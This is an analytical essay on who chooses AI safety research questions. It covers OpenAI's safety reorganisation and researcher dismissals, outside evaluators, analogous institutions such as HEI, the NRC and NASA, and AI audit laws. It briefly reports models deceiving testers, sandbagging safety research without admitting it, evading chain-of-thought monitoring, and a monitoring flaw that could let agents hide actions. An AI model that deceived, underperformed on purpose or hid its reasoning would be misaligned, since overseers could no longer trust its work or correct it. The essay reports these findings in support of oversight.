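The Next Web makes a good argument for spreading safety work across teams, because a central team can end up filing warnings that engineers never act on. The argument against it is that safety staff who report to the head of research have less power to delay a product. NASA made a similar change when it moved its life sciences into the organisation that ran human spaceflight, years before cutting them.

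OpenAI has nevertheless shown since July that it can stop a launch. It slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August. On 28 September it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and deceived people more, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. These decisions are evidence that release evaluation still works, but we can learn little from them about research that no launch requires. Chen justified the merger in terms of models and launches, and an arrangement designed around those could leave no one responsible for longer-term questions.

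David Robinson, who resigned shortly after that cancellation, had overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases and helped to write the Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that Robinson called for "new science" before anyone builds more capable models, to ensure that they behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators.

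Robinson's testimony carries some weight because it comes from someone who worked on release evaluation and thought it was not enough. But Robinson was judging the company's culture and gave no figures for how launches had affected research. Robinson also disclosed hiring a public relations firm, which is a reason to check the claims but not to dismiss them.

Some former employees' claims are easier to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's April 2025 framework had dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained to be better in dangerous fields. Anyone could confirm this by comparing the framework with the earlier version. OpenAI later tested its gpt-oss models in this way, so it did not abandon the practice entirely.

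### Permission to publish, and the economics dispute

Other complaints concern what staff could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of human-level AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was suitable to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such AI, left in October 2024 and cited publishing constraints as one reason, according to Obsolete. Brundage later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he has a continuing interest in outside scrutiny.

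A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's research into how AI affects the economy. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left the company in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. WIRED's other sources said the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms.

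Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a memo to staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects. Kwon argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as describe problems, because it also puts AI into the world. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous and said it covered both disruption and benefits.

Kwon's position is reasonable for a business, but it favours findings that come with a remedy, and a sound estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate may not have one. If OpenAI stopped commissioning such estimates, it would change what the public learned without altering any results. Control of an evaluation agenda works the same way. Economists elsewhere can still study jobs using public data, but they lack the company's records of how people use its products.

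Cunningham could see which papers met resistance, but he may not have known everything that managers considered. Someone would need the list of papers the team's members proposed, and the reasons for dropping any of them, to determine whether the team was becoming an advocate.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

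In public posts, the fired employees described the reasons they say OpenAI gave them, as KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR, with no details | Talking to METR was part of the job |
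| Wang | Opening an executive's email | Had access from earlier work and could not get it removed |

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of a press leak about designs that would make models harder to monitor, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the letter also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The letter urged OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable, and let its researchers speak openly with others in the field.

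OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed on auditors and monitoring, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. In the statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. In a statement to NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This implies that the work with the evaluator was part of the complaint.

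More details came out two weeks later. OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about "opaque recurrence", a feature of Astra that could make the model harder to monitor. When security staff had the researchers unlock their personal phones, they found that some Signal conversations were set to disappear, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Disappearing messages are consistent with either account. Careful people use them for security, but deleting messages also destroys evidence that could prove a leak or clear someone of it.

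The public does not know which policies the three broke, what they shared, who received it or who was behind the leak. No board member or executive has publicly confirmed approving their outside contacts. We cannot tell whether OpenAI punished other staff who handled information similarly. If it didn't, the researchers' advocacy would be a more plausible reason for the firings.

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of the Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board, as thezvi recounts. Two such episodes make it easier to suspect that the leak allegations were a pretext. But safety researchers also talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so a company enforcing its secrecy rules in good faith would probably still catch them more often.

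One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR and other auditors. Instead, on 16 November it signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to work as embedded evaluators.

### How fear of outside contact could narrow an agenda

Colleagues react to what they believe about a dismissal, whether or not it was justified. If OpenAI fired the three for a serious breach that it cannot describe, other employees would know only that three people who worked with outsiders had lost their jobs. They might stop suggesting questions to evaluators, who would never learn of the questions they had missed.

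The loss would mainly affect questions that require sensitive information. At a hypothetical company, staff might raise 40 questions a year with outside evaluators, 30 about published methods and 10 about unreleased models. If fear stops eight of the questions about unreleased models and none of the others, the total falls by only 20%, but questions about unreleased models fall by 80%. A company that counted meetings or joint papers would see only a modest decline.

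Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that when staff sought protection for whistleblowers in an open letter, OpenAI cited its existing anonymous "integrity hotline" in reply. A hotline is more useful to someone who wants to report misconduct than to an engineer who merely thinks an evaluator should look at a particular set of training data.

Clear rules would help more, and OpenAI could issue them without discussing anyone's dismissal. The researchers' letter asked the company to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, a request that thezvi calls a key early test. The rules could be strict, because companies reasonably worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Strict but clear rules would probably discourage fewer useful conversations than lenient rules with unclear limits.

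The November agreements set some rules, at least for embedded evaluators. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These terms make contact safer for approved staff, but unapproved staff cannot raise an awkward question with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

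Nobody has yet measured whether the dismissals frightened people. The letter claimed that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but the people who wrote it no longer worked at the company. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations.

### Findings unfavourable to the developer

Developers also publish findings that could hurt their image. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some work when told it was for safety research, and that the model did not admit this. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The result is a serious setback for Superalignment's idea of handing much of alignment research to an AI. The paper is also evidence that OpenAI still studies the problem more than two years after closing the Superalignment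 team.

Another OpenAI study that month, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, linked improvements in the first stage of training to models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down. If this trend continues, reading a model's reasoning will become a weaker safeguard as models improve. OpenAI had published evidence for the concern Korbak had been raising before the dismissals.

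In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, acknowledged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This means that lessons learned in one setting often fail to carry over to others. Alignment training is one of Anthropic's main methods, and the company relies on it to shape its models' character.

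Publishing an unsolved problem can draw political scrutiny. After OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent a letter asking why the company had released it. Flaws that a company has already repaired are much easier to discuss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how a US government team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. The company presented this as a success for working with governments. The reports on Astra's safety work and on monitorability are stronger evidence of openness because they describe problems without a ready solution.

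The public may see only a summary of an unfavourable finding. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their test of its internal monitoring but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The summary still revealed a weakness that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions.

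### Who speaks and what companies release

Former employees speak more freely than current ones, and those who left unhappy have more reason to speak. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or company shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from people who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so, and it dropped the terms in May 2024. Kokotajlo gave up shares to be able to speak, which makes it hard to attribute that criticism to self-interest. Other former employees joined competitors and might benefit if OpenAI looked careless.

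Some employees do voice concerns while still at the company. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a July 2026 petition for slower AI development across the industry, according to the researchers' letter as reported in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. While still at OpenAI, Korbak wrote publicly about being unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. However, the petition was about the speed of development, so signing it does not show whether someone thinks the company neglects safety science.

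Companies also select what the public sees, by choosing which unfavourable findings to release. This selection makes a company look better, while the selection in former employees' accounts makes it look worse. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so we cannot correct for them by taking the midpoint between the two.

More documents may become public through the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But lawsuits tend to bring out records of failures rather than of research that went ahead as planned. An outside organisation could get a fairer picture through an anonymous survey asking everyone on a company's safety teams, including people who left that year, how many of their proposed studies managers had approved, delayed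 or refused.

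## Institutions that take the choice of questions away from the sponsor

When one organisation chooses the questions, pays for the research and is affected by the results, a manager can quietly turn down an awkward study. Other fields have divided these roles among separate bodies, in some cases for about fifty years. None has eliminated the sponsor's influence, and each arrangement has made researchers dependent on someone new.

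### How the Health Effects Institute chooses a question

In the 1970s, American carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed about the health science behind new limits on exhaust fumes. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit, to produce research that both would accept. Greenbaum (2012), then its president, described its safeguards to Congress in *Testimony of Daniel S. Greenbaum*. The EPA and the motor industry provide equal shares of the core funding. Both must approve the board members, who cannot be their current employees. The board then appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors, according to slides HEI presented in 2022.

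The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) explains how a question becomes a study.

1. Every five years, HEI asks its sponsors, other officials, nongovernmental organisations and scientists what research they need, and writes a plan. The latest round took more than a year.
2. A research committee of outside scientists sets the final priorities and writes a call for proposals. Sponsors may comment on the draft.
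3. Outside experts score the proposals, the committee recommends the best ones, and the board approves them. Sponsors have no part in this.
4. The committee follows the work, and outside auditors check any study that regulators are likely to use.
5. A separate review committee examines the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes both, whatever the result.

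The second committee is useful because scientists who chose a study have a reason to judge it favorably. The process can also be quick. HEI issued a call for research on air pollution and COVID-19 in May 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It is usually slower, however. A 2023 workshop on fine particles led to a call in autumn 2024, with funding decisions due by June 2025.

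Sponsors still have influence when they suggest topics and when they decide whether to fund another five years. They base that funding decision on the plan, so a committee that wanted to study something both sponsors disliked would risk its own budget. The EPA's description of its current grant, reproduced by the data site HigherGov, refers to research needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors", while HEI says its committees have the final say. Having two sponsors with opposing interests helps because each will object to a question chosen to suit the other, but it helps much less when neither sponsor wants a question asked.

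Another weakness of equal funding is that either sponsor can shrink the whole programme without objecting to any particular study. The EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* records a grant of $25 million over five years. The next grant, which runs from September 2025 to August 2030, is worth $15 million, so the EPA's contribution has fallen from $5 million a year to $3 million, a cut of 40% before inflation. If the carmakers reduced their share to match, the core budget would fall from $10 million a year to $6 million.

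### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI is best known for checking other people's research. Harvard's Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study of 552,138 adults, using data from the American Cancer Society, found a difference of 17%. In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies to justify a new limit on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress attacked the methods, and some insisted that the researchers release their data. Others pointed out that participants had been promised confidentiality.

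According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. The EPA says that it, Congress and industry made the request, and all three supported the project. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition to choose a team and selected one led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions early on. Another panel reviewed the results.

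The team first repeated the original calculations and found a 28% difference in death rates where Harvard had found 26%, and 18% where the Cancer Society study had found 17%. It then tried many other ways of analysing the data. The link between fine particles and deaths tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school. It weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, it also became much weaker when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution over the years. The link persisted in all of these analyses, but the team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

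The EPA's critics got the independent check they wanted three years after the EPA had set its limit. It upheld the main findings they had attacked but gave them some new points to argue about. The case is good evidence that a jointly funded body can settle whether a disputed result is sound, but weaker evidence that such a body can choose its questions freely, because a public fight had already made this one impossible to ignore.

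### A nuclear regulator with its own research office

Congress tried a different separation after the disputes over reactor cooling. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It made a new energy agency responsible for promoting nuclear power and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, responsible for safety. The act also created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC, so the people who licensed reactors no longer had to ask the people building the breeder reactor for experiments.

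But the law tied the office to research that the NRC needed for licensing and related work. This protected the office from the promoters of nuclear power but left it exposed to the priorities of the NRC's licensing staff, whose written requests still start most of its projects. For AI, the equivalent would be moving the research agenda from a flagship programme to release evaluation.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 showed the danger of concentrating on one kind of accident. For years, licensing disputes and much of the research had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. The Pennsylvania plant lost its cooling water through a small valve that had stuck open, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC had published a large study in 1975 whose estimates suggested that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk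 than large breaks did, but it had not reorganised its work around that finding. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the preoccupation with large breaks. Afterwards the NRC greatly expanded its research on melting cores, which the old advisory committee had been requesting since the 1960s.

After this expansion, the NRC's research budget fell from roughly $200 million a year in the early 1980s to roughly $50 million by the late 1990s, a drop of about three-quarters even before adjusting for inflation. As early as 1986, the National Research Council published a report called *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research*. Some of the decline was reasonable, since utilities had stopped ordering reactors and researchers had answered many of the old questions. But an office whose mandate depends on licensing tends to shrink when there is little to license, even as existing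 plants age.

The office also depends on the industry for money and data. Since 1990, plant owners have paid most of the NRC's budget through fees. Congress still decides how much the agency may spend, so the owners cannot withhold money from a study they dislike, but they have a reason to lobby for a smaller research programme. The NRC can legally demand information from plants, but for statistics on how often pumps and valves fail it has relied heavily on a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island. The NRC also shares research with the utilities' research institute, and in 2005 the two published a joint method for estimating the risk of fires.

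Sharing data in this way is sensible because only operating plants can show how equipment wears out over decades. But even when a regulator chooses its own question, the data available to answer it may be limited to what the industry decided to record years earlier.

### Ranking questions before the money is spent

Space scientists in the United States have tried to influence NASA's agenda without controlling any money. About every ten years, the National Academies gather researchers in a field to rank what NASA should do next, in a process called a decadal survey. For the planetary science survey published in 2011, *Vision and Voyages*, scientists sent in about 200 papers arguing for their preferred questions and missions. Panels of specialists narrowed down the proposals, an outside firm estimated what the leading missions would cost, and a steering committee produced the final ranking.

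NASA followed the ranking fairly closely at the top and much less closely further down.

| Recommendation for 2013–2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| First large mission: a rover to collect Mars samples | NASA launched Perseverance in 2020 |
| Second: a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, if NASA could make it cheaper | NASA launched Europa Clipper in 2024 |
| Third: an orbiter and probe for Uranus | NASA did not start it |
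| Two new medium-sized missions | NASA chose one, Dragonfly |
| A competition for small missions every two years | NASA chose winners in 2012, 2017 and 2021 |

Dragonfly will go to Saturn's moon Titan, which NASA added in 2016 to the survey's list of medium-sized missions. An agency can therefore depart from the survey's ranking, but anyone can see when it does.

The survey also recommended that, if money ran short, NASA should first delay or simplify its largest missions and try hard to preserve grants for basic research and new technology. In 2005 NASA had done the opposite, cutting research to speed up a flagship. The rule had no legal force, and a ranking is most effective when someone with a budget wants to enforce it. In 2012 the White House proposed cutting planetary science by about a fifth, and Congress used the survey to argue for restoring some of the money. Congress also began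 funding a Europa mission before NASA asked for one.

The life and physical sciences had no such champion. Their own 2011 survey, which described the damage done since 2003, identified 65 high-priority pieces of research. NASA followed the advice about where to put the research much more readily than the advice about how much of it to do. It set up a new division for the field in 2011 and in 2020 moved the division out of human spaceflight and back among the other sciences. But the division's budget stayed below $100 million a year, and the next survey, in 2023, called for that budget to grow about tenfold.

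Decadal surveys are biased toward established fields, where most of the participating scientists work, so a question without a community behind it is unlikely to rank highly. NASA also pays for the surveys and helps to define what they cover. Ten years is far too long an interval for AI, but researchers could produce a shorter ranking every year without access to any unreleased model. A developer that ignored the top question would at least have to do so in public, but no legislature controls the developer's budget as Congress controls NASA's.

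### Tests of policies against funding bias

These three histories show that the jobs can be separated, but nobody assigned the arrangements at random, the way researchers did with Gujarat's pollution auditors. Medicine has worried about company money for decades, so one might expect it to have better evidence. Graham, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, looked for studies of policies meant to limit bias in drug and device research. They screened 6,385 articles from 2009 to 2023 and kept 81 papers containing 116 analyses.

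Of the 81 papers Graham and colleagues reviewed, only 16 examined what a policy had achieved, and just three of those used controlled experiments. Most of the other 65 counted how many journals had a policy or checked whether authors obeyed it. Almost all of the research was about requiring researchers to disclose their financial ties.

Disclosing conflicts of interest has not worked very well. In the median study, about a third of journal articles complied with disclosure rules. When researchers compared authors' statements with public databases of company payments, the median rate of complete agreement was 37%. Even accurate disclosures had little effect on readers. In a survey of American obstetricians and gynaecologists, 69% called disclosures important for judging a result, but in a randomised exercise, doctors from the same group did not discount the claims of authors with conflicts.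 A French trial found no evidence that disclosures changed family doctors' confidence in the conclusions of research summaries. Peer reviewers for a medical journal gave papers similar ratings whether or not they knew about the authors' conflicts.

The review searched one medical database for English-language papers about conflicts of interest, so it could easily have missed evidence on joint funding or random assignment from other fields. It shows that medicine has hardly tested the alternatives to disclosure, which is not evidence that they fail.

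AEF-1's checklist for AI evaluators relies largely on disclosure, but we should not expect an ordinary reader to adjust for the ties that evaluators disclose.

### Governments as evaluators of AI

Governments have gone beyond disclosure and started choosing some of the questions themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has its own staff and public money, and it also buys work from outside specialists. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, a notice from the British department that runs the institute, offered about £950,000 for help developing and running tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, and the institute specified the types of test it wanted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses a similar method. Under an agreement announced by the contractor Signature Science (2025), the centre can order tests of chemical and biological abilities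 one task at a time, up to a total of $3 million.

The UK institute can also support research that isn't required for a launch. In 2025 it started the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers working on how to keep AI systems under control. Some of the money comes from developers, since Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the project's backers, but the institute runs the grant competition.

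A government brings its own priorities to evaluation. When ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This removed a class of everyday harms from the agenda without any developer needing to ask. The institute also relies on developers to lend it models before release, as its unfinished tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. A company can therefore limit how much the institute finds out, even though the institute chooses its own questions.

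The European Commission has divided its questions into contracts. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* describes six.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- Cyberattacks
- Loss of control over AI
- Harmful manipulation
- Risks to society, such as the erosion of democracy
- Tests of how AI agents behave in long, open-ended tasks, to support the other five

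The contracts average about €1.5 million each. Each of the first five includes modelling the risk, building tests, supporting audits and continuing to analyse new dangers. Developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out the subject of the fifth contract. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won work on it after helping the Commission prepare its code of practice for AI companies.

The Commission sets the subjects, and the contractors decide much of the detail. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* explains that the winners of the first contract will supply descriptions of possible attacks, tests for each one, and assessments of leading models. This gives them considerable influence, because the description of an attack largely determines which tests follow. But categories fixed in a tender can become outdated, and no contractor is assigned to a new danger that fits none of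 them.

Public money has not yet created many new evaluators. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, leads a group that includes SaferAI, whose staff scored the developers' safety frameworks, and SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI. SecureBio (2026) calls this its second major government contract, after one from the US centre. These contracts give SecureBio customers other than developers, which should make it easier to refuse a bad offer from a company. They also mean that two governments and at least one developer rely on the same small group of biologists, and changing who pays those biologists will not correct their habits or recover the questions they overlook.

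### Donors and pooled funds

Charitable money currently gives evaluators the most freedom, because a donor can support a group for several years without specifying each test. But there are few donors, many of them share an interest in catastrophic risk, and some are close to the industry. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, launched an institute called AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). It had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors want more accountability and know where the problems are. He may well be right, but any who hold shares in a developer could lose money if an audit went badly.

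A pooled fund would replace a few donors with a larger and steadier source of money. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press in July 2025 would have each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators who worked with only one company would have to stop working with that company after a set period.

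This would stop a company from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The proposal is much vaguer about who would choose the questions, calling for a list of approved methods that changes as the technology develops, drawn up with help from industry, academics and nonprofits. A company that could no longer pick its evaluator could therefore still have a large say in what every evaluator tests. Unlike HEI, the fund would not get half its money from government, and its income would fall whenever companies spent less on AI. A voluntary member that disliked the fund's questions could leave. Italy avoids that problem in medicine by taxing drug companies to pay for research in the public interest, an approach that Graham and colleagues recommend to other countries.

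AI developers already have a smaller pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up with help from philanthropists. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the work the fund has supported. The test is valuable, but it informs OpenAI's release decisions, so pooling money does not necessarily direct it to questions unrelated to a release.

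### Control of access

The table compares these arrangements on the six points of control. It leaves out decadal surveys, which affect only the choice of question, and donors, whose terms vary too much to summarise.

| | HEI | NRC research office | UK institute | EU contracts | Proposed pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Research committee | Regulator | Institute, within ministers' limits | Commission | Unclear |
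| Evaluator | Research committee | Regulator | Institute | Commission | Fund |
| Money | Government and carmakers | Mostly plant owners' fees, set by Congress | Mostly taxpayers | Taxpayers | Developers |
| Access and time | HEI, for studies it funds | Regulator, with industry data | Developers, before release | Developers, unless the law compels them | Developers |
| Interpretation | Researchers, then review committee | Regulator | Institute | Commission and contractors | Evaluator |
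| Publication | HEI | Regulator | Institute, apart from sensitive details | Commission | Unclear |

Developers have conceded less on access than on anything else. HEI can write access into its contracts because the researchers it pays produce the data. Greenbaum told Congress that HEI has a contractual right to see everything behind a study it funds. A fund that pays an AI evaluator gets no such right, because the model belongs to a company the fund isn't paying.

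The Six Cities reanalysis is a closer parallel, since HEI did not own those data either. Harvard and the Cancer Society agreed to hand them over, and both had a strong reason to do so because the EPA's new limit rested partly on their findings and critics would not accept those findings on trust. AI developers would have a similar reason if something they wanted, such as permission to sell a model or affordable insurance, depended on an outsider having seen the evidence.

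## What laws and company agreements say about who sets the questions

Some American lawmakers want to make outside inspection a condition of developing the most powerful AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed their own agreements with evaluators. Most of these texts contain detailed rules on who may evaluate a developer and how the evaluator stays independent, but far fewer on who decides what the evaluator looks for.

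### The terms side by side

Of the three states with laws on the most powerful AI models (Illinois, California and New York), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 2028, a company that trains such models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year.

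California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria, and no developer has to hire an IVO. The companion bill sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell certain kinds of AI audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

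Connecticut is running a pilot. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a programme in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. (The official analysis places the pilot in a bill called SB 5, while Kalkar and colleagues cite HB 5222.)

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. NPR reports that the act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is much like one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

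The most ambitious text, the FRONTIER Act, is only a proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in a House committee. It would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations licensed by the Department of Commerce.

| | California (SB 813, AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | Connecticut pilot | EU Code | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) |
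|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed; voluntary; criteria due 2028, register 2029 | Signed; audits due from 2028 | Enacted; voluntary | In use; voluntary | Proposed |
| Question | Whoever hires the IVO, using the IVO's methods | Statute and the developer's own framework | State AI and privacy law | Four risks fixed by the code; developer identifies others | Statute; IVO proposes methods, government approves them |
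| Evaluator | Client | Developer | Company, from those approved | Developer | Developer, from those licensed |
| Money | Client, at market rates | Developer | Usually the company | Usually the developer | Developer |
| Access and time | By contract | What the audit needs; developer may restrict notes and copies | Depends on the pilot's rules | "Adequate", as arranged by the developer | What the assessment needs, including staff |
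| Interpretation | IVO | Auditor, on compliance only | Approved organisation | Developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | IVO |
| Publication | Audit report goes to the client | Developer publishes a redacted report | Depends on the pilot's rules | Developer reports to the AI Office | Report goes to government and developer together |

None of these regimes both lets the evaluator choose any question and requires the developer to cooperate. California comes closest to giving evaluators a free choice, because an IVO proposes its own tests, but it imposes no duty on developers. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require developers to cooperate but limit which questions the evaluator can choose.

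### Independent answers to a fixed question

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must know how to audit and have people with technical expertise in AI safety.

The auditor's job, though, is to judge whether the developer has complied with the act, which requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, but the developer decides where the thresholds are and which tests show that a model has crossed them. An auditor can report that a developer skipped a test only if the developer had promised to run it.

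This could reward companies for promising less. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to ten kinds of test on each model and it completes nine, while another commits to three and completes all three. The first has run three times as many kinds of test, but its auditor must describe a deviation, while the second gets a clean report. The law reduces the temptation a little by making a company publish and justify any major change to its framework within 30 days, but a company that commits to few tests from the start has no change to justify.

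The question an audit asks also determines which records the auditor can see. An auditor in Illinois may see all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Records about a risk outside the company's framework are usually not necessary for checking compliance with it, so the auditor usually cannot demand them. Honest auditors in Gujarat measured only the pollutants listed on their form. An Illinois auditor would be limited in the same way, but the company being audited would have written much of the list of what to check.

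Compliance audits are still useful. An annual auditor would have had to report a lapse like xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card. A fixed question is also fairer to the company, which knows in advance what it has to do. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected even to the Illinois audits, saying the state would be making private parties judge safety. That objection would be stronger against an auditor free to ask anything.

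A developer cannot drop a question set by statute, but an evaluator cannot easily widen it either. Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A flaw that contributed to ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each would fall outside this definition, despite the total of 400 deaths.

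### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and includes a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It adds a second check for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A licensed IVO would assess whether each of these companies has a good enough framework and monitors and reduces its risks well enough. The compliance auditor would still check whether the company follows its framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, draws the same distinction.

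Under that second check, an IVO could conclude that a developer had left out a catastrophic risk and recommend adding it. The bill also gives the IVO an incentive to look for such omissions, because the government could revoke the IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. The IVO would have to report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavourable report. The IVO would also have to include in the report any material limit on scope or access.

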